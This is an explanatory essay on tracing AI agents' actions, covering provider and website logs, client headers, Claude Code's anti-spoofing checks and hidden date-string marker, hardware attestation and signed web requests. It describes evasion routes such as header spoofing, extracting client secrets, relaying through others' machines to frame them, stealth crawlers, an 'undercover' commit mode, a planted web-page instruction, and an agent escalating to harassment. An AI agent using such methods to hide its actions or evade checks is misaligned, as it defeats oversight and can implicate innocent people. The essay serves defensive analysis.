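# Tracing an AI agent's actions when its operator controls the client software

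## Who controls what when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose steps towards a goal and then carries them out, such as reading web pages, sending messages, filling in forms, and writing and running code. The person or organisation that deploys the agent is its operator. Most operators rent a capable model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which hosts the model and responds to requests sent over the internet. The program that sends those requests and carries out the actions the model selects is the client software, also called a harness. It usually runs on the operator's machines, and the operator can rewrite any part of it.

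Agents are hard to trace because any label on their traffic comes from software the operator controls. A website can see what an agent did to it, but it can't rely on the label to identify the agent. In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose agents, working with several outside services, have got onto a defence contractor's network without permission. An AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection, and nobody will take responsibility for it. The name includes a build number but is almost no help in tracing the AI, because any program could have sent it.

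Attribution means linking an agent's action to whoever or whatever is behind it. How far an action can be traced depends on which machine performed each step and who keeps the records.

### One form, step by step

Suppose an operator runs an agent that collects price quotes. The agent has to read a supplier's web page and send an enquiry through its form.

1. **The agent reads the page.** The client software, on the operator's machine, requests the page from the supplier's web server. The supplier's log gains a line: the time, the page, the network address (IP address) that the request came from, and the headers, which are short labels that the client software attaches to describe itself. The operator may keep a log too, and can edit or delete it.
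2. **The client software calls the model.** It sends the provider the operator's instructions, a list of tools that the model may request, and the text of the page. The operator is free to shorten, translate or rewrite that text first. From here the work happens on the provider's machines. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, assume that the provider keeps, for a limited time, the input and output of each call, the time, a session identifier and the customer account.
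3. **The model returns an instruction.** It does not touch the form. "The model never runs anything on its own," explains Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers. The reply is a structured request: the name of a tool, say one for submitting forms, and the values to put in. The provider logs it as output.
4. **The client software submits the form.** This is the operator's machine again. Nothing forces the client software to do exactly what the model requested, or to do it at all. The supplier's log gains a second line, and the supplier now has the enquiry itself.
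5. **The client software reports back.** It sends the result to the model in a new call, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. The provider's log now includes a statement that the form went through. That statement is the operator's.

So the supplier knows about the form but not which account was behind it, while the provider knows the account but never saw the form arrive. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. Only the operator has both pieces of information. The provider's log does contain the model's request to submit the form, but the operator names and describes the tools, and the model, as Anthropic explains, never receives the code behind them. A logged request is therefore good evidence of what the model returned and much weaker evidence of what the operator's machine then did. The supplier doesn't know which provider to ask, or which session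 (a connected series of model calls under one account) to ask about among the many running at that minute.

Investigators do close this gap in individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders, and Chocron and colleagues accept that these methods are sufficient for such cases. But they object that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can trace them. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was traced only when the company's inquiry connected with a separate one at OpenAI. Chocron and colleagues propose planting distinctive content where the agent will read it and having the provider search for it.

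### Software, model, account, person

People who study network intrusions distinguished several possible answers to "Who did this?" long before there were AI agents. Clark and Landau, in *Untangling Attribution*, distinguished the owner of a machine, its location and the individual responsible for its actions. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguished the machine, the human at the keyboard and the party ultimately to blame. He compared the problem to a road death in which John Doe's car may have killed the pedestrian even though John Doe wasn't driving.

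Attributing an AI agent's action can mean identifying any of four things: the client software that made the request, the model that chose the action, the account used for the model calls, or the legal person (a human being or a company) responsible for the action. An investigator can be certain of one of these without knowing the next.

Knowing which client software an agent uses does not establish which model it runs on. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes a guide to running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Kimi K3. Once the user changes some settings, the model calls go to Moonshot's servers. A website operator who correctly recognised Claude Code and complained to Anthropic would be contacting a company that had never received those calls.

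Proving that a model produced a given text also doesn't identify the account that used it, because a popular model has many customers. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its parameters are public, several companies may be hosting it, and an investigator can only guess which one to ask.

The step from account to person fails in more ways, and there is recent evidence for most of them. The account may be stolen, in which case the name on it belongs to a victim. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reported a warning from the security firm Mandiant and Google's threat researchers that criminals were hijacking companies' access to models, sometimes running up fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reported that an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal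 forums runs on stolen API keys, the secret strings a provider uses to identify which account to bill.

The account may also be fake or shared. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that the company linked to three Chinese AI laboratories. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Accounts can also be shared for legitimate reasons. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway* covers companies that route their employees' requests to the provider through their own relay. Employees sign in to the relay with a credential from their employer, so the provider may have a record of only the employer.

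*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents are not legal entities, so the law needs to identify the person behind them. The paper uses "identity binding" for the process of authenticating someone's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, which need not make the identity public. Arbel and colleagues call tying each action to a human principal "thin" identity, and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. Even a verified name may belong to a straw principal, a real and identifiable legal person who isn't the party actually responsible. He, Shan and colleagues warn of this problem in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes a national identity system for agents in China.

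Partial answers are still useful. Lin notes that identifying the machine often provides clues to the person behind it. Anthropic traced fraudulent accounts to named laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. The names on the accounts did not identify the laboratories, and each further step required more evidence.

### Careless and hostile operators

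Chocron and colleagues sort harmful agents by what the operator intended. In one of their examples a company tells its agent to reduce cancellations; the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. In another, a badly configured price monitor floods someone else's service with requests. These operators are careless, and they have done nothing to hide. The default labels are still on their traffic and the account is probably in their own name. Almost any tracing mechanism will find them. (There is an awkward case in between, where a web page contains a planted instruction and an agent with an honest operator obeys it. Tracing then leads correctly to the operator, and the instigator is someone else.)

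A hostile operator knows the tracing mechanisms and tries to defeat them or make them implicate someone else. Chocron and colleagues model a similar adversary, who fully understands their method and can rewrite everything the model reads. This adversary cannot change the provider's logs after a call, see the investigators' request, or make an honest provider report a false match.

That adversary wants only to escape. Others may want to frame someone else, which is an old aim. Clark and Landau describe identity thieves who log in as their victim "to lay a false attribution trail". A forged trace is arguably a worse failure than a missing one, because it can get an innocent customer cut off or prosecuted rather than just leaving a case unsolved.

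There are two reasons to judge every mechanism against a hostile operator, even though careless operators may well be more numerous. First, operators who mean harm are the ones with a motive to hide. Second, a mark that anyone can forge is poor evidence even against a careless operator, because the accused can say that someone else forged it.

### Four questions for any mechanism

Four questions bring out most of what matters about a tracing mechanism:

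1. Can the operator leave the mark out?
2. Can the operator forge it to implicate someone else?
3. Can the operator alter the record afterwards?
4. What does it identify: software, model, account or person?

The IP address in the supplier's log is a good test case. A sender can put a false source address on its traffic, but replies then go to the false address, and submitting a web form requires a two-way exchange. As Clark and Landau argue, the address is therefore often valid. The operator can't leave it out or simply invent one, but can go through another person's machine. In Lin's scenario, a man in Greece has taken over the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas and uses it to attack a US Defense Department computer. The operator can therefore implicate someone else by breaking into or renting a relay, but can't alter the record without breaking into the supplier's server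 as well. The address identifies a network connection, which is not yet any of the four. The internet company may be able to match it to a subscriber, unless it has already discarded the records or has many customers sharing one address.

If marking is optional, the receiving party can learn almost nothing from a missing mark. Suppose a site gets 1,000 requests, of which 90 come from honest agents that carry a mark, 10 from a hostile operator's agent that doesn't, and 900 from people with ordinary browsers. Setting the marked requests aside leaves 910, of which 10 are hostile, so the hostile share rises only from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Inspecting the unmarked requests more closely may not help much either, because an agent's browser label can be the same as an ordinary browser's. Simon Willison, a software developer, published the headers from a visit by ChatGPT's agent in August 2025.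 They included a cryptographic signature, but the browser label was that of ordinary Chrome on a Mac.

If the receiving party refuses unmarked traffic, a hostile operator must obtain a mark or stay out, and tracing then depends largely on whether marks can be forged, stolen or bought. A public website that turned away every visitor without an agent's credential would also turn away its human readers, so the rule suits services built for software better than ordinary pages. Even the Chinese system that He and colleagues describe leaves the choice to each service, so gateways that do not require accountability may accept calls without a credential.

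### Three deployments

The quote-collecting agent ran on its operator's machines and called a hosted model. Chocron and colleagues call this the default way to deploy a capable agent. The split in evidence described above applies to this arrangement, and the four questions have different answers in each of the two others.

In one, the agent runs on the provider's machines. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a remote browser that visits public pages and enters information in fields, so the whole quote enquiry could happen there. The provider then controls the client software, and the user cannot strip its labels. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, this browser signs its requests so websites can verify that they came from ChatGPT. The signature headers listed there don't identify a user or account, but they do identify ChatGPT, so the supplier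 would at least know which company to ask.

The provider also has fuller records here. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that a session in its hosted service is an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, so new entries don't change old ones. The customer can still delete the whole session, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, and so has some control over the record. Customers can also have Anthropic run the loop that calls the model while the tools run on their own infrastructure. The form would then be sent from the customer's network, and the provider would again depend on the customer's report of what happened.

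In the remaining arrangement, the operator runs an open-weight model on its own hardware. There is no provider or account, and the operator controls any log of model calls. The supplier has its two log lines and the text of the enquiry, and an investigator has whatever the network and any payments reveal. Chocron and colleagues put such agents outside the scope of their method. They argue that malicious operators mostly use hosted models anyway, because these are easy to get and more capable. This incentive lasts only as long as the models an operator can run alone are noticeably worse for the job.

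## Client headers and checks that the client is genuine

The easiest way to find out what sent a request is to read the label on it. Client software attaches labels to web requests, model calls and code, and two Google engineers have proposed one for email. The operator can edit all of these labels, so each is only as reliable as the supporting evidence from outside the operator's control.

### Labels on requests, code and email

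With each web request, a browser or crawler sends a User-Agent string, a line of text giving its name and version. OpenAI's documentation for website owners lists four automated visitors, each with its own string. GPTBot collects training material, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for search results, OAI-AdsBot checks pages that advertisers submit, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages when needed to answer a user's question. Site owners can use these names in robots.txt, a file for asking crawlers to avoid some or all of a site's pages. The web's protocols don't verify the string. ChatGPT-User's begins with "Mozilla/5.0", although Mozilla has nothing to do with it. Browsers began copying that prefix in the 1990s to get pages that servers were reserving for Netscape's browser, code-named Mozilla, and clients still send it.

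Client software also identifies itself to the provider. Claude Code puts a short "attribution block" before its instructions to the model. The block contains the client's version and a fingerprint computed from the conversation. According to Anthropic's guide for companies that run their own relays, Anthropic and the cloud companies hosting Claude read this block for attribution. Other headers carry an ID for each helper agent, which "identifies an agent, not a person or a device".

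Recent versions of Claude Code also report which tools ran in the previous step and how long each took. This narrows the observability gap a little, because the provider learns that the client ran a form-submission tool, for example, and not only that the model requested it. But the report comes from the operator's machine, and a setting can turn it off. Another setting removes the attribution block from most requests. It exists because some relays have to reshape what they forward, so a missing block is not a sign of bad intent.

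Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, stores each change as a "commit" with an author's name and a message. By convention, a line in the message starting with "Co-authored-by" credits a second contributor. Claude Code adds such a line for Claude by default, but the user can switch it off. Whoever makes the commit controls all these names, so anyone can credit Claude with code it never touched or put a colleague's name on an agent's work. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents, including the message, so deleting the line later changes the identifier, and anyone with an earlier copy can notice. This check can't detect that the line was left out from the start.

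Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code in March 2026. *Inside Claude Code* reported that the code included an "undercover mode" for committing to public repositories without any sign of the agent. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth*, an analysis of the leaked source, places this mode in the build for Anthropic's own staff, not the one customers get.

*Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026) proposes two new header fields for email. "Agent-of" gives the addresses of the humans responsible for the agent that sent the message. "Agent-attribution" holds a machine-readable description, for cases such as one party delegating to another. An agent that creates a second agent should pass the responsible person's details to it.

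The proposal relies on email's existing defences against forgery. Under the DKIM standard, the sending domain signs the message with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Recipients who use the new fields must check both the signature and that the responsible person's address belongs to the domain that signed. A hostile operator with its own domain therefore can't name someone at an unrelated company, but it can name an invented person at its own domain or leave the fields out. Chuang and Gustafsson call the field "simply a claim by the sender". The check is weaker for public webmail, because it compares only domains and millions of strangers share one. Whether one customer could name another would depend on what the mail service lets its customers write.

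### Checking a crawler's address

An impostor can copy a User-Agent string in seconds, so many crawler operators also publish a list of their IP addresses. OpenAI has one for each of its four bots. When a request labelled ChatGPT-User arrives, the site checks whether the sender's address is on that bot's list. If it is, the request almost certainly came from a machine that OpenAI uses, because a sender that needs a reply can't simply make up its address. An impostor would have to send traffic through one of those machines to pass the check. If the address isn't on the list, the label is false or the list is out of date.

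All this assumes that the agent browses from a fixed set of machines belonging to its provider, but many agents don't. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, note that many browsing agents use a Chromium-based browser with a generic User-Agent string, and that some run on the user's own computer over a home connection. To a website, the agent's address and User-Agent string then look just like the user's. No provider could publish a list of its customers' home addresses, and websites that relied on such a list would also treat all other traffic from those households as the agent's.

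Shared cloud addresses cause a similar problem. The site can see that a request came from a hosting company, but many of that company's customers may be using the same addresses. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* gives shared infrastructure as one reason why legitimate agents lack a verifiable identity, and adds that some published lists are incomplete or poorly maintained. Its headline figure is that 80 per cent of AI agents don't properly identify themselves, but DataDome sells bot protection and doesn't explain how it chose or counted the agents.

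Even a correct match does not show who was using the machine. DataDome describes a case of someone using ChatGPT's infrastructure for an SQL injection attack, which slips database commands into a website's input. Such an attack comes from a provider's genuine machines, so it may well pass an address check. The site's operator would then know to ask OpenAI, which would have to identify the account from its own records.

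### How often labels are false or missing

To test whether websites verify the user-agent string, DataDome sent requests with a false ChatGPT-User string to 698,214 of them. It reports that 79.7 per cent let the request through and 17.8 per cent blocked it. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses this bot uses, so the sites could have detected the false requests by checking where they came from.

DataDome's test suggests that most websites don't turn away requests with a false ChatGPT label, even when they could have checked it. The test doesn't establish DataDome's conclusion that nearly 80 per cent of websites can't tell a real AI agent from an impostor. A site that lets everyone read its pages would have let the request through whether or not it could detect the false label. A second run with an ordinary browser string would have shown how many sites treated the ChatGPT label differently.

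False labels also lead sites to attribute traffic to the wrong party. DataDome describes a surge of visits to one site that appeared to come from ChatGPT users but came from scrapers making 22 requests a second through home internet connections. One session opened 109 product pages in five seconds. Anyone reading the site's statistics would have thought the traffic came from ChatGPT.

A dispute about Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search engine, shows how hard it is to count undeclared traffic. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and sells them bot protection, received complaints from customers who still found their content in Perplexity's answers after blocking its declared crawlers. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how it tested this. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine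 had indexed, used robots.txt to tell all crawlers to stay away, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When it then asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity gave details of their content.

Cloudflare traced this to a visitor that had the User-Agent string of Chrome on a Mac, used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, and switched between networks. It estimated the undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT's declared crawler read robots.txt and stopped, and no other visitor followed.

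Perplexity denied most of this. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity said Cloudflare had counted traffic from BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers, and that Perplexity itself made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. That would be at most 1.5 per cent of Cloudflare's lower estimate.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The test on new domains is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages by some undeclared route, and a few visits through a rented browser would be enough to explain the result. But the figure of millions of requests a day depends on Cloudflare's method for recognising the crawler, which combined machine learning with network signals and which outsiders can't check. If many customers rent browsers from the same service, an outsider may recognise the service correctly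 and still blame the wrong customer.

Commercial bot detection also misses agents that have no obvious reason to hide. Wang and colleagues tested seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, and Cloudflare's bot detection identified only one.

Sites can sometimes spot a false label because it clashes with the rest of the request. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) logged visits from six agent systems to a website of their own. AutoGen sent an inconsistent User-Agent string, and Browser Use broke the rules for a group of headers that browsers add to show how a request came about. They also note that earlier researchers caught large numbers of bots that claimed to be browsers but opened their encrypted connections the way a simple download tool does. Such clashes expose careless operators, but a hostile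 operator can make the signals agree, and software for imitating another program's connection set-up is already public.

### Claude Code's attempts to prove it is genuine

A provider is better placed than a website to check that a client is genuine because it writes the client software. It can build in a test that other programs should fail and refuse calls that don't pass. Anthropic has tried this with Claude Code, mainly to protect its prices.

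Anthropic sells individuals a flat-rate subscription, for up to $200 a month, that they can use through Claude Code. It charges developers who write their own client software by the amount of text processed. One user quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily cost more than $1,000 at those rates. OpenCode, a rival coding agent, sent headers that made it look like Claude Code so that its users could use the cheaper subscription.

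In January 2026 Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, announced that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". The change blocked clients that imitated Claude Code, but it also triggered abuse filters that automatically banned some users by mistake, and Anthropic had to reverse those bans. OpenCode's developers responded with their own $200 subscription, which reportedly sent traffic through a business connection to the model. The change seems to have succeeded in pushing heavy users towards channels that Anthropic approved, but it was less reliable as evidence about any particular account, given the mistaken bans.

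Claude Code's source code leaked on 31 March 2026, revealing what one of the checks looked like. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* gives the length of the leaked code as roughly 512,000 lines. Fortune (2026) reported that an early version had already exposed its original code in February 2025.

According to *Claude Code's Defense in Depth*, the main program leaves a blank in each request, and a lower-level part of the software fills it with a computed value just before the request goes out. Anthropic's server checks this value to decide whether the request came from a real copy of Claude Code. Because the value is added so late, someone who alters only the upper layers of the program can't easily interfere with it. The leak did not include the source code for the lower-level part.

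Anthropic's server can recompute the fingerprint in the attribution block from the message to check whether a relay changed the text on the way. A random guess at the fingerprint will be right about once in 4,096 tries, and a single match or mismatch is weak evidence. A high rate of mismatches across thousands of requests from one account would suggest that something between the client and Anthropic was rewriting them.

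The person who owns the computer can eventually defeat either check. A genuine client can produce the right value only if everything it needs is in the program or within its reach, and the program is on the operator's machine. Keeping the source code private slows people down, but every customer has the compiled version, and a determined engineer can study how it behaves. An operator who can make the genuine program do the calculation on request doesn't need to understand it. Copy protection for films and games has long had the same problem, because it has to give customers the means to unlock a file and also keep those means from them. A password's holder wants to keep it secret, whereas here the secret is meant to stop the operator who holds it.

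*Claude Code's Defense in Depth* argues that the server is still a last line of defence, and that the real aim may be to make imitation difficult enough that most people give up. The second point is stronger, because a server can only examine what reaches it and can't tell a perfect copy of the value from the original. But Anthropic can change the calculation in a new release, which forces imitators to start again. If the operator is hostile, a correct value is therefore weak evidence that a request came straight from an unmodified client. A wrong value is fairly good evidence that it didn't, although a relay or a bug could also be the cause.

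Checks like these also cause problems for honest customers. According to Anthropic's guide, the attribution block used to contain a token that changed with every request. This stopped relays from saving money by reusing earlier work when a request began the same way as a previous one. Since version 2.1.181, the block has stayed the same throughout a conversation when requests go through a company's own relay. Claude Code also has an automatic mode that sends proposed actions to a classifier for review. This mode could stop working when users of earlier versions switched the block off, because Anthropic's server could refuse the review requests as unidentified. The client now includes the block in those requests on some direct connections, even if the user has switched it off.

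#### The hidden marker

Anthropic also tried a check that customers weren't supposed to notice. Claude Code tells the model the date in an ordinary sentence. At the end of June 2026, a Reddit user and an independent developer, Thereallo (2026), showed that the client could alter this sentence to carry a message. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reported that the client checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the user's model calls went through an address linked to China or to a Chinese AI laboratory. The client recorded the results by choosing between apostrophes that look almost identical and by changing the punctuation of the date, so a person reading the sentence would see nothing odd.

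Shihipar called the marker "an experiment we launched in March", meant to catch unauthorised resellers and to stop other companies from training their models on Claude's output. The Reddit user dated it to a version released on 2 April. Shihipar said that the team had since added stronger measures and that the next day's release would remove the marker.

The marker contained much less information than some of the coverage implied. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* found that it could distinguish at most eight combinations of answers and didn't identify a device or a person. The client skipped the check when it was connected to Anthropic's normal address, but ran it for a company using a legitimate relay. Penligent considers it likely that Anthropic's servers read the marker, but nobody outside Anthropic has evidence of what the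 servers did with it. Anthropic had published no detailed account as of 7 July, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026), so outsiders can't know how many resellers the marker caught or how many innocent customers it flagged.

The marker depended entirely on secrecy. A resold request passes through the reseller's own relay before it reaches Anthropic, so the resellers it was meant to expose could erase it once they knew about it. Penligent points out that an ordinary company, unaware of the marker, was then easier to classify than a sophisticated abuser.

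The marker's discovery had other harmful consequences. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* reported that a Chinese government-affiliated vulnerability database told users to uninstall or upgrade affected versions, and that Alibaba told its employees it would ban Claude Code from 10 July. Penligent saw no sign that the marker let anyone run commands, steal credentials or collect files, so "backdoor" is the wrong word for it. But Claude Code can read a user's files and run programs, so customers who find one hidden signal in it have reason to wonder about others.

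### Hardware-backed attestation

If the operator can extract a secret from a program, the obvious remedy is to store the secret in a chip instead. Many computers contain a security chip called a trusted platform module, and some server processors have a protected area with a similar function. These can produce an attestation, which is signed evidence of the software a machine is running. Phone makers and cloud companies already use attestation, and it could also be applied to an agent's client software.

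The process begins with measurement. Before the computer runs a piece of software, it computes a hash of it, a short number that changes completely if even one character of the program changes. The chip folds each hash into a stored value:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(program))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. Software can add to the stored value but can't set it directly or return it to an earlier value without restarting the machine. The final value therefore depends on every program in the chain, from the start-up code through the operating system to the client, and on their order.

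The party that wants assurance, which could be the provider or a website, then requests a signed report by sending the machine a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with its stored value, using a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report made before a change to the software.

In the last stage, the verifier checks that the signature is valid, the manufacturer has certified the key as belonging to a real chip, and the random number is the one it sent. It then compares the stored value with the values expected for approved software releases. It must also tie the report to the traffic it is about to accept. Otherwise, an operator could use a genuine client on one machine to produce reports and send requests from a modified client on another. Designers usually prevent this by having the measured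 program create a new key, including that key in the report, and requiring later messages to use it.

If all this works, it improves on Claude Code's computed value in two ways. First, reading the program no longer reveals what is needed to forge the proof. Second, each chip has its own key, so the manufacturer can withdraw trust from a single chip that someone has broken into. When every copy of a program shares one secret, extracting it from one copy compromises them all.

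A hostile operator may still be able to defeat hardware attestation, because the operator has the chip. In October 2025, an academic attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully updated server machines using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access, which a computer's owner has and most criminals who break in remotely do not.

Even if the chip were unbreakable, the report would show only which program is running, not what someone is using it for. An unmodified copy of Claude Code takes instructions from the operator, reads files the operator supplies and uses tools the operator has written. A coding agent also does much of its work by starting other programs, and when one of those sends a web request, the request comes from software the report may not cover. Unless the report includes the client's settings, it also won't show which model the client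 is using, since Moonshot AI's instructions for running Claude Code on its own model require no change to the program.

An operator can also choose different client software. To prevent that, a provider would have to refuse every model call that lacked a report from an approved client. Anthropic might do this for its flat-rate subscriptions, which already require its own software. It could hardly do it for all customers, because a large part of its business is selling model access to developers who build their own clients. Even a provider that did refuse these calls could not restrict people running open-weight models.

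Websites face a similar choice, and any client check they required would also apply to human visitors. Google's 2023 proposal for such a check in browsers, Web Environment Integrity, drew public criticism.

### The dispute over Web Environment Integrity

Web Environment Integrity was a proposal by four Google engineers to let websites ask a browser for proof that it was running on a genuine device. The browser would get a signed verdict from an "attester", such as the service that already checks apps on Android phones, and pass it on to the site. The engineers hoped this would help sites deal with fake engagement on social media, fraudulent advertising traffic, cheating in games and mass break-ins to accounts. All of these are harder to tackle when a bot can claim to be any browser.

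Most of the opposition was about who would decide which devices counted as genuine. The attesters would probably have been the companies that make the major operating systems, one of which also makes the most popular browser. Sites could have used the verdict to shut out people with unusual systems, modified phones or browsers from small developers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal and warned that attempts to detect non-human traffic would probably obstruct assistive technology, automated testing, web archives and search engines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people's computers would send websites information about them, even against their wishes.

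Google's engineers had anticipated some of this. They wrote that the feature shouldn't interfere with browser extensions or create a new way to track people from site to site. They were also considering a "holdback" to stop websites from requiring a verdict. On a small percentage of visits, a browser that could give a verdict would act as if it couldn't, so a site that turned away everyone without one would lose some legitimate visitors.

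Critics doubted that the holdback would survive pressure from websites that wanted certainty. It would also have made the system less effective against a hostile operator, but still useful. Suppose a site has 1,000 honest visitors whose devices can all provide a verdict, plus 10 bots that can't. With a holdback of 5 per cent, 50 honest visitors arrive without a verdict, so one in six of the 60 visitors without one is a bot. The site can't fairly block that group, but it has good reason to give it an extra test. A missing verdict becomes weaker evidence of a bot as more honest people use devices that can't provide one, and those were the people the critics were worried about.

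Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower feature for media embedded in Android apps. Apple was already using the same idea. Its Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, let a device prove to a website that it is genuine, mainly so that its owner can skip the puzzles sites use to screen out bots. Apple split the work between separate parties, so the one that checks the device doesn't learn which site the user is visiting. This partly answers the privacy objection, but it also makes the token useless for tracing, because a site with a complaint can't work back from the token to the device.

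AI agents have since weakened the case for this kind of check. It works best against bots that run on cheap servers and pretend to be phones or laptops. Claude for Chrome, however, runs as an extension in an ordinary browser on its user's computer. A device check that did not interfere with extensions, as Google's engineers intended, would accept the agent's requests as well as the user's.

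## Cryptographically signed requests

A digital signature is much harder to fake than a User-Agent string. It proves that whoever signed a request had the secret key that matches a public key published at a particular web address. DataDome dates OpenAI's first signed agent requests to 25 July 2025. OpenAI says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host large numbers of websites, now check these signatures automatically.

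As with DKIM for email, the sender signs a request with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If one character of the signed text has changed, the check fails. The public key can't be used to make signatures, so it is safe to publish.

### Signing and checking a request

Web requests often pass through relays that add or rewrite headers, so a signature over the whole request would often become invalid in transit. The standard *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421; Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) solves this by letting the signer choose which parts to sign. The signer lists those parts in a header, and both sides write them out in the listed order, one per line. The signer signs the resulting text, and the receiver checks the signature against its own copy.

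RFC 9421 doesn't settle which parts a bot should sign or where a website should look for the public key. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, adds those rules. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version, which works as follows:

1. **The signer publishes its keys.** It puts its public keys in a file called a key directory. By default this is at a fixed address on the signer's own domain: the domain name followed by "/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory".
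2. **The agent signs each request.** It must sign the domain name of the site it is visiting, or the full address of the page. It must also sign a header called Signature-Agent, which gives the location of the keys. The signed text includes a creation time, an expiry time, an identifier computed from the public key, and the tag "web-bot-auth". Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time no more than 24 hours ahead.
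3. **The site finds the key.** It fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks out the key with the matching identifier.
4. **The site checks the signature.** It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, tests the signature with the public key, and makes sure the expiry time hasn't passed.

A request can pass this check, fail it, or be left undecided because the site couldn't get the key. Meunier and Major want sites to treat undecided requests separately, because an offline directory is no evidence against the signer.

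The Signature-Agent header is only a claim, like a User-Agent string, until the site has found the key in the directory. The site also has to record which address each key came from. If it files keys by identifier alone, it may successfully verify a request with a key from one domain and then attribute the request to a different domain that the sender has named. The site would then wrongly blame the owner of the second domain, who couldn't detect the error because the site would never fetch that domain's directory.

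Copying someone else's public key is less dangerous. Jonathan Hoyland warned at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address (IETF minutes, 2025). But the copier can't sign anything with that key. Under the current rules, the signature also covers the Signature-Agent header, so a request signed in the name of chatgpt.com can't later pass as one from the copier's domain.

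RFC 9421 is a standard, but Web Bot Auth is not yet one. The IETF set up a working group in October 2025 and gave it until April 2026 to send finished specifications to the IETF's steering group. The working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September 2026, and that version had not gone to the steering group. Companies have been using earlier versions.

### The request Willison captured

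Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, set up a page on his own website, asked ChatGPT's agent to visit it, and logged what arrived. The request contained three headers for the signature. Their contents were as follows:

| Item | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | https://chatgpt.com | Gives the location of the public keys |
| Signed parts | Domain, method, path and Signature-Agent | Tie the signature to one type of request for one page on Willison's site |
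| created | 1754340838 | Gives the time of signing: 20:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025 |
| expires | 1754344438 | Sets the expiry time, exactly one hour later |
| keyid | Starts with "otMqcjr17" | Picks out one key in OpenAI's directory |
| nonce | A long random string | Lets the site notice a second copy of the request |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Separates this signature from ones made for other purposes |
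| alg | ed25519 | Names the signature method |
| Signature | 64 bytes, encoded as text | Is the value that the site tests with the public key |

Willison's hosting company received the request about two seconds after the agent signed it. The key was evidently not specific to Willison, because engineers at SeatGeek, a ticket marketplace, published code for checking ChatGPT's agent that contains the same key identifier. The request's Signature-Agent header contained a bare web address, but the current draft requires a labelled list so that several parties can sign one request. Sites may still accept the bare address.

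The signature left out much of the request. The User-Agent header indicated Chrome on a Mac, while another header gave the platform as Linux. Neither header was part of the signed text, so a relay could have changed both without invalidating the signature. The agent also didn't sign the query string (the part of a web address after a question mark) or the body, which usually contains the data submitted in a form.

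A signature that doesn't cover the request body has limited value as evidence. Suppose an agent that collects price quotes signs its form submission this way. The supplier can show that the signer approved a submission to that page with a particular time on it, but not what the enquiry said, because the supplier could rewrite the enquiry in its own log and the signature would still be valid. Meunier and Major let signers protect the body by adding a hash of it and signing that too. They don't require this, because most automated requests only fetch pages and because a signer would have to hold the whole body in memory before sending it.

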